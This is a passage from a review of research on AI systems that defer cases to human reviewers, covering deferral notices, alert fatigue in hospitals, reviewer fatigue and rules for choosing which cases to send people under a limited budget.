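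The 198 participants each judged 80 photographs that the AI had deferred. With each photograph, they saw a notice that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, both, or neither. The researchers picked the photographs so that the AI's prediction was right for exactly half.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No deferral notice | 58.4% | About 56.5% |
| Deferral notice | 61.9% | About 59% |

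The notice on its own raised accuracy by 3.5 points. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy, with or without the notice. People found the photographs that the AI got wrong harder to judge, and they followed its prediction more often when they were unsure. On these photographs, accuracy fell to 41.9% when people saw only the prediction, compared with about 51% in the other conditions. Raters who saw an AI's verdict on doubtful sentences over-relied on it in the same way.

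Bondi and colleagues think the notice may have made people concentrate harder, but did not record how long people took. The benefit may also have arisen because participants assumed the photographs without the notice were easy and looked at them less carefully. The AI had deferred every photograph, but participants did not know this and saw the notice on only half. In a real queue where every case carries the same notice, that contrast would disappear, and some of the benefit might too. Two experts on the Serengeti photographs also did better with the notice, but the researchers doubt that the results would hold for other tasks or levels of expertise.

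A notice can also change which mistakes people make. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) had 259 clinicians from nine US states diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of them or none. The AI scored each condition separately, and the clinician always made the final decision.

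The clinicians first judged three patients without AI. For the next six, some saw every score, while others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of unreliable ones. The researchers had picked the unreliable scores by hand, and only about 10% of them were right. These are the clinicians' results on the conditions with unreliable scores:

| | No AI | Unreliable scores shown | AI deferred |
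|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses correct | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Missed when the condition was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diagnosed when it was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Treatment decisions correct | 64% | 53% | 58% |

Hiding the bad scores prevented most of the harm to diagnostic accuracy. But when the AI deferred, clinicians missed more conditions and made fewer false-positive diagnoses than they did without AI. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, though this could be chance. Missed treatments rose by a statistically significant 35% relative to the rate without AI.

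The diagnostic rates imply a signal detection *d*′ of about 0.9 both without AI and when the AI deferred. The clinicians were equally good at telling who had the condition, but they seem to have wanted more evidence before diagnosing it when told the AI had deferred. If they had treated the message as neutral, neither rate should have changed.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message as a sign that the condition was absent. All of them had passed a check question on the fact that it didn't mean this, but they may not have kept that in mind. Alternatively, the scores still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other conditions. A clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia and no score for heart failure might settle on pneumonia without considering heart failure. This couldn't happen in a queue with only one question per case.

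Clinicians rated the patients as slightly harder when the AI deferred, and extra deliberation may not have helped. The three patients without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference. Clinicians who saw the unreliable scores missed more diagnoses than they had without AI.

In both the Serengeti and hospital studies, hiding an unreliable prediction was better than showing it, but the deferral notice had different effects. Compared with receiving no information, photograph reviewers did better with a notice, while clinicians were no more accurate and became more reluctant to diagnose and treat. A system that asks about several conditions at once may need to display a note beside a missing prediction saying that the condition is still possible, although neither study tested such wording.

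Delegation can also affect how people feel about the work. *Human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) compared people who judged cases that an AI had delegated with people who judged randomly chosen ones. Delegation improved performance, satisfaction with the task and self-efficacy (confidence in one's own ability). Part of the improvement may be a selection effect, because the two groups judged different cases, and a rule that takes people's strengths into account can send them cases that they are better at than usual. The result is still a useful exception because it shows that receiving deferred cases doesn't have to be discouraging.

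### Telling reviewers what mix to expect

If people wrongly expect an even mix, the simplest remedy is to tell them the actual mix. Pesenti and colleagues propose warning reviewers that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, but they did not test this. An organisation could estimate the mix from a recent sample that experts had checked, and would have to update the estimate whenever the model or the threshold changed.

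The little evidence available suggests that such statements can move people's cut-offs. In an experiment by Kunar and colleagues, 60 people without medical training looked for cancers in 500 mammograms, 4% of which had one. Some received false reports that they were missing about 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. This group then missed fewer cancers than people without feedback, but also raised more false alarms, and their *d*′ did not change. A false report that they were doing better than average made no difference. In a second experiment, false reports about both kinds of mistake produced more false alarms without reducing misses.

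These reports were about people's errors, and an honest statement about the mix of cases might work less well. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) notes earlier findings that expectations affect searches differently depending on whether they come from instructions or experience. A moderator who is told that 90% of a queue is harmless may behave differently from one who has learned it from a month of decisions.

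Telling reviewers the mix can also make them miss more of the rare cases. Suppose a reviewer is as good at telling galaxies apart as the participants were, knows that 90% are smooth and treats both mistakes as equally bad. With the best cut-off, this reviewer would be right on about 91% of the queue, compared with the participants' 65%, but would recognise fewer than one in five of the non-smooth galaxies, compared with the participants' 86%. If the rare cases are the ones that matter, reviewers also need to know how much worse it is to miss one than to raise a false alarm, because the cut-off formula uses both this number and the mix.

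### Adding ordinary cases to the queue

Another remedy is to add cases that the AI would normally decide itself, so that the reviewers' queue looks more like ordinary work. None of these studies tested this in a deferral system. The galaxy experiment comes closest, because it compared a lopsided mix of cases with an even one.

To balance the 90% smooth queue, an organisation would have to add 120 non-smooth galaxies to the original 150. If people then judged every image as accurately as the balanced group did, they would get about 12 more of the original 150 right, or about one for every ten galaxies added. The gain would come entirely from the smooth galaxies, because the balanced group was less accurate on non-smooth ones than the group that saw the 90% smooth queue.

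In screening, adding ordinary cases to the deferred ones could make radiologists miss more cancers, because readers tend to miss more of them when they are rarer (the prevalence effect). At the 0.20 threshold in San Francisco, 2.2% of the scans left to radiologists showed cancer. Adding an equal number of scans that the AI had cleared would lower this to about 1.2% and double the number of scans to read. To counter the prevalence effect, a screening programme would have to add scans with known cancers instead.

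Adding positive cases has had mixed results in laboratory studies. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, which also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials (test images with a known target) did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

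Inserted cases may be more useful for measuring reviewers than for changing how they judge. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely add scans with known answers to the normal workload to check how many cancers radiologists miss. A moderation team could do the same with posts that experts had already decided, and could also check whether reviewers' cut-offs had moved. The inserted cases would have to be hard to recognise and rare enough not to change the mix. In the hospital study, no radiologist reported noticing that a scan had been inserted.

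## Alert fatigue and the load on reviewers

A reviewer's decision on a case can also depend on how much work came before it. Such effects can have quite different causes, though people tend to call them all fatigue.

Alert fatigue develops when people receive many alerts, most of them false or unimportant, and learn to respond less often or less carefully. Attention can also decline when someone does the same task for a long time, even if every alert is accurate. Reviewers can also become exhausted when automation handles the easy cases and leaves them only difficult or disturbing ones.

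A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another. Doctors who have learned to ignore an alert will probably still ignore it after a break, because the alert is no more accurate than before. Adding easy cases might relieve a moderator who sees only difficult posts, but if those cases arrive as alerts, they also increase the share of alerts that are false.

### Why most alerts can be false

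Suppose security software checks 10,000 logins, 100 of them by intruders. It flags 90% of the intruders' logins and 5% of the legitimate ones.

| | Intruders | Legitimate users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alert | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 alerts, or 15.4%, are true. Catching every intruder would raise that share only to 16.8%, because the false alerts from the 9,900 legitimate logins would remain. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise the share to 47.6%.

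If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alert, finding one intruder takes 65 minutes on average. An alert is worth checking when the chance that it is true, multiplied by the harm of missing a true one, exceeds the burden of the check. Here, a miss has to be at least 6.5 times as bad as a check. A break-in easily meets that threshold, but a reminder about paperwork may not, and a busy doctor can reasonably dismiss it.

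*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) describes a habit called probability matching, in which people respond to alerts about as often as the alerts turn out to be correct. An analyst who checked a random 15.4% of the alerts would find about 14 of the 90 flagged intruders and miss the other 76.

Choosing which alerts to ignore works much better. Suppose 500 of the alerts come from a crude rule that catches 20 intruders, and 85 come from a better rule that catches 70. An analyst who ignores only the crude rule's alerts has 85% less work and still finds 70 intruders. But the analyst must be able to see which rule produced each alert.

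### Sepsis alerts

Hospitals have the same problem with software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model from Epic, a medical records software company, updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes. In August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals used the current version. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). They set the threshold at each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

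| What counts as a true alert | Share of alerts that were true | Alerts per true one |
|---|---|---|
| One flag per visit, if the patient developed sepsis later in the visit | 13%–26% | 4–8 |
| Any score above the threshold, if sepsis followed within 12 hours | 3%–5% | 21–35 |
| Any score above the threshold, if sepsis followed within 4 hours | About 1%–4% | 24–69 |

The number of false alerts per true one depends heavily on whether the hospital counts patients or individual predictions. A patient whose score stays above the threshold for six hours produces 24 high scores, and if sepsis develops a day later, all 24 are false by the 12-hour definition. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that about 14.5% of flagged patients developed sepsis, but only about 4% of individual predictions above the threshold were right, which is roughly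 24 false alerts for every true one.

The share of flags that are true depends on both prevalence and the false alarm rate. Sepsis occurred in 1.8% of the visits analysed at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 4.1% at the University of Michigan. Even so, 20% of flags were true at MetroHealth, compared with 13% at Michigan, because the model wrongly flagged about 4% of patients without sepsis at MetroHealth and 17% at Michigan. At Oregon Health & Science University it wrongly flagged about 12%, but 26% of its flags were true, the highest share of the four, because sepsis was most common there (6.4%).

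Wong and colleagues also simulated silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one. That greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. Ignoring them all could delay patients' care, because the true alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff ordered a test or an antibiotic that suggested they suspected sepsis. The study measured how accurate the alerts were, but not how often staff ignored them or whether the alerts prevented any deaths.

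### How often doctors override drug alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, excessive doses and drugs that interact badly, and records whether they follow or override each warning. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimated that doctors override 79.8% of interaction alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Only five of the 44 studies it reviewed assessed clinical outcomes.

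Many overrides are justified, for example because the patient has taken the two drugs together before without trouble. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System*, researchers deliberately sampled drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, and judged only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), an earlier review of 23 studies, reports that experts judged 12% of overrides of interaction alerts appropriate in one study of outpatients and 84% in another of intensive care patients. The alerts and the experts' criteria differed, so the figures don't show that the intensive care doctors had better judgement.

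*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions at a large teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2%. If that share held for all the overrides, most would have been harmless, but about 1,100 would have needed attention. One pair of blood-thinning treatments triggered almost half the alerts, so correcting the rule for that pair could have removed many of them.

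Even prescribers who override many alerts may usually be right to do so. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* sampled 496 overrides from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. The 158 inappropriate overrides included 34 that raised the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction, and 26 that raised the risk of heart damage.

Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed compared harm after appropriate and inappropriate overrides. In one intensive care study, there were 16.5 potential or definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. In another study, of dose alerts, the rates were 5.0 and 1.3. Inappropriate overrides therefore seem to put patients at greater risk, but these comparisons don't show how many resulted from alert fatigue, since a rested doctor who sees few alerts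 can also misjudge one.

### Workload, repetition and familiarity

Ancker and colleagues studied what makes clinicians stop responding to alerts. They analysed about 1.3 million reminders, such as those for vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 drug alerts. These went to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City between 2010 and mid-2013.

If overload were the cause, clinicians should accept fewer alerts when they have more work, more complicated work or more alerts that tell them nothing new. If familiarity were the cause, they should often accept a new alert at first and then gradually stop. The results for reminders, after adjustment for other differences between clinicians, were:

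| Difference | Acceptance of reminders |
|---|---|
| 100 more patient visits a year | No clear difference |
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower |
| Repeats make up 5 percentage points more of all reminders | 10% lower |
| A new reminder becomes familiar | An early peak and decline for only one of six reminders |

About a quarter of the reminders a typical clinician received were repeats, meaning the same alert to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. When clinicians had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode its repeats 88% of the time. Among new reminders, only the one for flu vaccination showed an early decline in acceptance, possibly because patients later in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

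If the 30% difference is causal, adding a reminder can reduce the total number clinicians accept. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit and accepted 19.4% of them, or about 0.62 per visit. With 4.2 reminders and a 30% lower acceptance rate, the clinician would accept about 0.57 per visit.

The study compared different clinicians, however, so the difference may not be causal. Those who received many reminders may have had sicker patients and good reasons to put off a routine screening test. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which simple overload doesn't explain. Nurse practitioners were over four times as likely as doctors to accept drug alerts, although both groups accepted fewer than 1%. Acceptance may therefore depend partly on training or professional role.

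The results also don't rule out either of the other explanations. The number of visits in a year can't show whether a clinician ignores more alerts at the end of a long day. In an earlier trial that Ancker and colleagues cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, as the familiarity explanation predicts.

### Override and approval rates as evidence of inattention

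Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of alert fatigue. That review used the number of alerts as a substitute for fatigue. Ray and colleagues argue that override rates are more informative when researchers compare types of alert. Doctors who override every type at the same high rate may have stopped reading the alerts, while large differences between types suggest that they are still making judgements, even if some are wrong. Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a lasting fall from a known baseline in how often people respond appropriately.

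The same caution applies to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code and often ask a developer's permission before they act. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful. A careful developer who approves every harmless request and rejects nine of the harmful ones has an approval rate of 99.1%. A developer who approves everything without reading has a rate of 100%. The two rates differ by less than one percentage point, even though the second developer stops none of the harmful actions.

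A developer who approves requests quickly may be inattentive, or may recognise routine commands at a glance. To tell which, a company would need to know how many harmful requests each developer rejected, which it could measure by inserting harmless test requests that look dangerous.

A reviewer who agrees with a wrong answer may still have been trying. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses rated how worried they were about intensive care patients. Their ratings were 53% to 67% better with the AI's most accurate predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with its most misleading ones. The researchers concluded that the predictions had changed how participants thought about the patients, and that lack of effort did not explain the results.

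People can also ignore alerts without feeling tired of them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some staff reported less fatigue from alerts of little use because they had stopped relying on them. A survey of fatigue could therefore miss some of the alerts that staff ignore most.

### Attention during a long session

Tired reviewers may have lapses, when they answer without properly looking at the case. Suppose a reviewer lapses on 10% of yes-or-no cases and guesses those at random. Accuracy would fall from 98% to 93.2% on easy cases but only from 70% to 68% on hard ones, because guessing lowers accuracy less when the reviewer was already often wrong. Such lapses would make the selection effect look smaller even as the reviewer got worse. If tired reviewers instead cut short the extra thought that hard cases need, the selection effect would grow.

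Some measurements from real work show a decline in reviewers' performance. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* cites a 1997 study of mammogram reading in which radiologists' correct recall rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings.

But accuracy does not always fall in a short session. In the galaxy experiment, it stayed level over 150 images. In Evans and colleagues' three-hour test session, radiologists missed fewer cancers than in normal work, although the higher prevalence of cancer probably helped. People can also improve with practice. The raters who checked Gemini's sentences improved between experiments.

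The type of task may explain some of these differences. According to research cited in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, performance on simple, repetitive tasks often declines exponentially, fastest at the start. On complex tasks, it tends to stay steady for a while, then drop and level off, so a short test could end before the drop.

### A deferral rule that allows for fatigue

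That paper, from April 2026, presents a method called FALCON, which changes its deferral decisions as the reviewer gets tired. It models a reviewer's accuracy as a function of *n*, the number of cases the reviewer has already judged in the session. Accuracy first rises to a peak as the reviewer warms up, and then follows

accuracy = lowest + (peak − lowest) / (1 + e^(*k* × (*n* − *m*)))

where *m* is the number of cases at which accuracy is halfway between its peak and its lowest level, and *k* sets how steep the drop is. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 100 cases, the curve gives:

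| Cases already judged | 0 | 5 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 100% | 96% | 83% | 73% |

Cases that the AI decides don't add to *n*, and the reviewer recovers only between sessions. FALCON uses both the image and *n* to assign each case to the reviewer or the AI, so it may send a hard image to a fresh reviewer but leave an equally hard one to the AI later in the session.

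The researchers trained FALCON by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct decisions. They set lower and upper limits on the share of cases it should defer, such as 55% and 65%. During training, the penalty for deferring grew when FALCON deferred too many cases, and another penalty pushed it to defer more when it deferred too few. This controls the average share over many sessions, but a single session can still exceed the upper limit.

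On four sets of images, FALCON beat the best of four other deferral methods by between 0.9 and 3.0 percentage points. These figures are averages over every possible split of the work, from all human to all AI. The advantage depended on how quickly the simulated reviewer tired, as these results for photographs of 100 kinds of object show:

| Simulated reviewer | FALCON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
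| Stays accurate | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| Normal fatigue | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Rapid fatigue | 72.4% | 67.4% |

The methods in this table were trained and tested on the same fatigue pattern. FALCON still led by 2.5 to 4.6 points when tested on a pattern it had not been trained on.

No real reviewers took part in these experiments. The researchers drew fatigue curves from ranges they had chosen with reference to psychological research. In one further test, they applied the decline from the 1997 mammogram study to simulated decisions about images of colon tissue. FALCON again performed best, which shows that it can handle a decline of that shape, but not that pathologists tire in the same way.

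The simulated reviewers also make mistakes at random, so at any given point in the session they are as likely to be right on the hardest image as on the easiest. The benchmark therefore contains no selection effect. Each image adds the same amount of fatigue, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification. Because FALCON tends to send hard cases to people, reviewers in a real queue could be less accurate and tire faster than those in the simulation.

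*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) also used simulated people. Choosing annotators partly by their mood and fatigue reduced labelling errors, but the simulation was built on the assumption that tired annotators make more errors.

### When only difficult cases are left

Automating the clear cases can make a reviewer's day harder even if the number of cases doesn't increase. Suppose a moderator needs 30 seconds for a clear post and 39 for a difficult one, about the ratio that Davidson found in his experiment with paired posts. If 80% of posts are clear, the moderator can decide about 900 in eight hours. If software then takes over all the clear posts, the moderator can decide only about 740 in the same time. If the platform kept the old quota, the moderator would have about 18% less time for each difficult post than it needs.

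Time pressure can make reviewers more lenient. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a study of patent examiners who got less time for each application when they were promoted. After a promotion, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

When software takes over the clear posts, moderators may face longer decisions and also lose the short rests those posts gave them between difficult ones. A queue full of violence or abuse can also harm them, even if their decisions stay accurate. None of the moderation studies described earlier followed the same moderators as software took over their easy posts, so the size of the effect on accuracy is unknown. A platform could test this by giving some moderators a mixed queue and others only difficult posts, then comparing how well the two groups judge the same difficult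 posts.

### Workload caps and seeded errors

Naito proposes a cap on review time for institutions such as patent offices and journals, where anyone can submit work and AI makes it cheap to produce. Each institution would plot daily workload against errors, such as wrong approvals and decisions that it later reversed, and do this separately for each type of task. It would then keep workload safely below the point at which errors begin to rise. If the cap were 100 hours a week for all examiners together, they would carry unfinished work over to the next week. (The resulting delays matter when choosing a deferral threshold.)

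Ordinary records can hide a decline, because an institution learns mainly about the errors that its reviewers catch. Suppose 2% of submissions contain a serious error, and that the number of submissions doubles while the share of errors that reviewers catch falls by half:

| | Submissions | Errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10,000 | 200 | 160 (80%) | 40 |
| After | 20,000 | 400 | 160 (40%) | 240 |

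Reviewers report 160 errors in both periods, but they miss six times as many in the second. Naito therefore suggests regular audits in which the institution plants errors among the real submissions. Evans and colleagues similarly suggest adding scans with known answers to radiologists' work.

Small audits can't reliably detect modest changes in reviewers' accuracy. If reviewers catch 80% of errors and an audit contains 50 seeded errors, the measured rate could easily fall anywhere between about 69% and 91% by chance. Reliably detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take roughly 290 seeded errors before the change and 290 after it. The seeded errors would also have to be as hard to spot as the real ones in the queue, because catching obvious mistakes doesn't show how well someone reviews difficult cases.

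Seeded errors can also separate the effect of fatigue from the effect of harder cases. Busy days may bring harder submissions, which would explain part of any link between workload and errors. If the institution places seeded errors of equal difficulty at random points in the day, any difference between the shares caught in the morning and in the evening reflects the reviewers.

The proposal is theoretical, and its simulations model how soon submissions outgrow review capacity, not reviewers' accuracy. It also assumes that errors stay low until the workload reaches some threshold, then rise. If accuracy instead falls from the first case, as it may on simple, repetitive tasks, there is no threshold, and the institution has to decide how much accuracy it is willing to lose.

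## Choosing a deferral threshold for a limited reviewer budget

If reviewers make more mistakes when they have too much work, an organisation has to choose which cases to send them. The right choice depends on how often the model is wrong, how often the reviewers would be wrong on the same cases, and how long each review takes.

### From Chow's rule to the reviewer's own errors

The oldest rule, from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), assigns every review the same cost. A pattern recognition system should defer whenever its chance of being wrong is greater than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs $10 and an error costs $50, that ratio is 0.2, so the model should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability doesn't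 matter above that threshold, so the model should answer whether it is 88% or 96% sure.

Many organisations can't weigh the minutes a review takes against the harm an error causes, especially when errors can kill people. They may instead set a maximum error rate for the cases the model keeps, or a maximum share of cases to defer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule. The system ranks cases by the model's expected loss and defers those above some threshold, choosing at random among cases exactly at the threshold.

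The threshold also measures the benefit of deferring slightly more cases. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the slope of Chow's curve of errors against deferrals equals the threshold. At a threshold of 0.2, the next 100 cases sent to review would contain about 20 of the model's errors, compared with five at a threshold of 0.05.

Reviewers will not correct all 20 errors, though, and will overturn some right answers. Chow's *c* can account for these mistakes if reviewers are equally accurate on every case. Otherwise, the cost of deferring has to vary by case, as in the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). Mozannar and colleagues use the reviewer's error as the cost of deferring, with an optional extra penalty, and allow a limit on the share of cases deferred.

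Suppose a reviewer's time on one comment costs as much as 0.05 of an error. Deferring is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an error by more than 5 percentage points:

| Comment | Model's chance of error | Reviewer's chance of error | Chow's rule with *c* = 0.2 | Rule that counts the reviewer's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic joke | 48% | 46% | Defer | Keep |
| New slang | 30% | 5% | Defer | Defer |
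| Quoted insult | 15% | 3% | Keep | Defer |

The model keeps the comment it is least sure about, because the reviewer is hardly any better at judging it.

### Gain per reviewer minute

With a fixed number of reviewer minutes, the organisation should rank cases by

gain per minute = (expected loss if the model decides − expected loss if the reviewer decides) / minutes needed for the review

and defer from the top until the time runs out. If a deferred case brought less gain per minute than a case left with the model, moving time from the first to the second would reduce the total loss.

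Suppose reviewers have 1,000 minutes for two groups of cases, and all errors are equally bad:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 500 | 500 |
| Model right | 50% | 70% |
| Reviewers right | 55% | 90% |
| Minutes per review | 6 | 2 |
| Extra correct decisions per 100 minutes | 0.8 | 10 |
| Cases reviewed in 1,000 minutes | 166 | 500 |
| Extra correct decisions in total | About 8 | 100 |

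If cases were ranked by the model's uncertainty alone, reviewers would spend all their time on group A, raising overall accuracy from 60% to about 60.8%. Spending that time on group B instead would raise accuracy to 70%. Each minute of review improves accuracy 12 times as much in group B, because reviewers improve on the model by four times as much there and take a third of the time per case.

The cut-off in this ranking is the number of correct decisions that one more reviewer minute would add. When the budget is below 1,000 minutes, another minute adds 0.1 correct decisions because it goes to group B. Beyond that, it adds only about 0.008 because only group A is left. If reviewers cost $30 an hour, an extra correct decision costs $5 in group B and $60 in group A. A manager who values a correct decision at $20 should pay for 1,000 minutes and no more.

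Any threshold determines how many more healthy cases reviewers must read to keep one more positive case in the review queue, even if nobody has calculated the number. In the San Francisco mammography data, the threshold that maximised sensitivity plus specificity meant reading up to about 131 more healthy scans to keep one more cancer in the queue.

In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) proved a similar result for any number of people and models that can each take a limited share of the work. Each case should go to the person or model with the highest expected accuracy after subtracting a "shadow price" for their capacity. With one person and one model, this means setting the threshold on the difference between their expected accuracies. The model's uncertainty matters only as far as it helps predict that difference.

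Wu and colleagues treat each share as a quota that must be filled, but a review budget is usually an upper limit. Once reviewers are no better than the model on the remaining cases, another minute of review adds no value, and the rest of the time is better spent on something else.

The ranking isn't always optimal when reviews differ in length. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Is Not Review Value* that exact selection is a knapsack problem, in which the aim is to fit the most valuable set of items into a limited space. If ten minutes remain, a six-minute case with a gain of 0.30 gains more per minute than either of two five-minute cases with gains of 0.24, but the two shorter cases fill the time and together gain 0.48. This hardly matters with hundreds of short reviews, because the ranking can never lose more than the gain from a single case.

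A live system can't rank cases that haven't arrived yet, so it can set a threshold from past data and defer any new case whose gain per minute of reviewer time is higher. Wu and colleagues adjust the threshold as cases arrive, raising the penalty for deferring to a reviewer who has received more than the planned share and lowering it for one who has received less.

### Correcting Jigsaw's measure for moderators' mistakes

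Kivlichan and colleagues developed their measures at Jigsaw for choosing which comments to send to moderators who can review only a set share. They trained classifiers on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on a million comments from about 50 news sites. The simulated moderators could review between 0.1% and 20% of the comments.

Accuracy was a poor measure of classifier quality. A standard classifier's accuracy rose from 92.3% on Wikipedia to 96.3% on the news sites. But its area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, fell from 0.97 to 0.78. Only about 2.5% of the news comments were toxic, so a classifier could miss many of them and still be accurate. The researchers therefore preferred to measure the AUC of the whole system, after moderators had corrected the classifier's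 predictions for the comments they received.

By that measure, uncertainty-based review beat toxicity-based review at every review budget tested. On the Wikipedia comments, changing the review rule helped more than any change to the model. Across the study, uncertainty-based review raised review efficiency (the share of reviewed comments that the model had got wrong) by more than 30 percentage points and the system's AUC by about 0.01.

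Uncertainty-based review had higher review efficiency at small budgets, but toxicity-based review overtook it as the budget grew, and did so sooner on the news sites, where toxic comments were rarer. At small budgets, toxicity-based review mostly sends moderators obvious insults that the model has already classified correctly. As the budget grows, it reaches comments that the model has wrongly called toxic, and these false alarms were more common than missed toxic comments. The system's AUC was still higher with uncertainty-based review.

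All these results assume perfect moderators. Subtracting real moderators' error rate on the deferred comments from review efficiency accounts for their mistakes. In the fact-checking study of Gemini's sentences, perfect reviewers would have raised accuracy from 87.7% to 93.5%, almost four times the gain from the actual majority votes, which raised it to 89.3%.

No one has measured moderators' errors on the comments in Jigsaw's study, but correcting for them could remove much of the advantage of uncertainty-based review. Suppose uncertainty-based review leads by 30 points in efficiency, and moderators are wrong on 5% of the most toxic-looking comments and 30% of the most uncertain ones. Its lead in corrected efficiency would then be only 5 points. At budgets where the two methods are close, a small difference in error rates could reverse their ranking.

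Kivlichan and colleagues also suggest sending moderators a mix of highly toxic and highly uncertain comments if a platform can remove posts only with a moderator's approval. On such a platform, moderators have to review even the obvious violations.

### Several reviewers with separate limits

Most organisations have several reviewers, who differ in skill and available time. Sending each case to the best available person sounds sensible but can waste that person's time. Suppose two reviewers can each take one case:

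| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer's chance of being right | 95% | 90% |
| Second reviewer's chance of being right | 90% | 60% |

If the first reviewer takes case 1 because 95% is the highest accuracy, the second has to take case 2, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. Swapping the cases raises that number to 1.80.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, avoid this problem by assigning cases in batches. Their method predicts how likely each reviewer is to be right on each case, then looks for the assignment with the lowest expected cost that keeps every reviewer within their workload limit. Training requires only one reviewer's past decision per case, which is what most organisations have.

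The researchers tested the method on synthetic applications to open bank accounts, about 1% of them fraudulent. A separate model flagged suspicious applications, which were divided among nine simulated analysts and a classifier, either equally or in one of four unequal splits. The method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. Its advantage was roughly the same over an earlier method that picks the highest-rated reviewer and moves to the next when that reviewer has no capacity left.

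In one of the six settings, where a missed fraud cost about 88 times as much as a wrongly rejected application, the method did no better than assigning cases at random. It could not reliably predict which analysts would be right in that setting, and optimising assignments is of little use without good estimates of reviewers' errors.

Alves and colleagues also warn against training the classifier and the deferral rule together. Joint training lets the classifier specialise in the cases it will keep, which can improve the combined system, and Mozannar and colleagues favour it for that reason. But the classifier then performs worst on the cases that people normally take. If half the reviewers are off sick, it has to decide cases it was never trained to handle. An organisation whose staffing varies is probably safer training the classifier on every case and keeping the deferral rule separate.

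Wu and colleagues tested their method on several pairs of decision-makers, including a pair of language models and a person paired with an image classifier. The system learned which member of each pair was better at what as it assigned the work. It made fewer errors than random assignment at every division of work they tried, though it didn't always beat the better member of the pair. Random assignment is a weak comparison because it ignores everything about the case. The experiment doesn't show how much the method would gain over ordinary uncertainty-based deferral.

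Having to learn each model's strengths during the task also increased errors. When two models each classified half of a set of medical images, the error rate was about 23%, compared with 16% for a benchmark that had this information from the start and no capacity limits.

### When deferred cases have to wait

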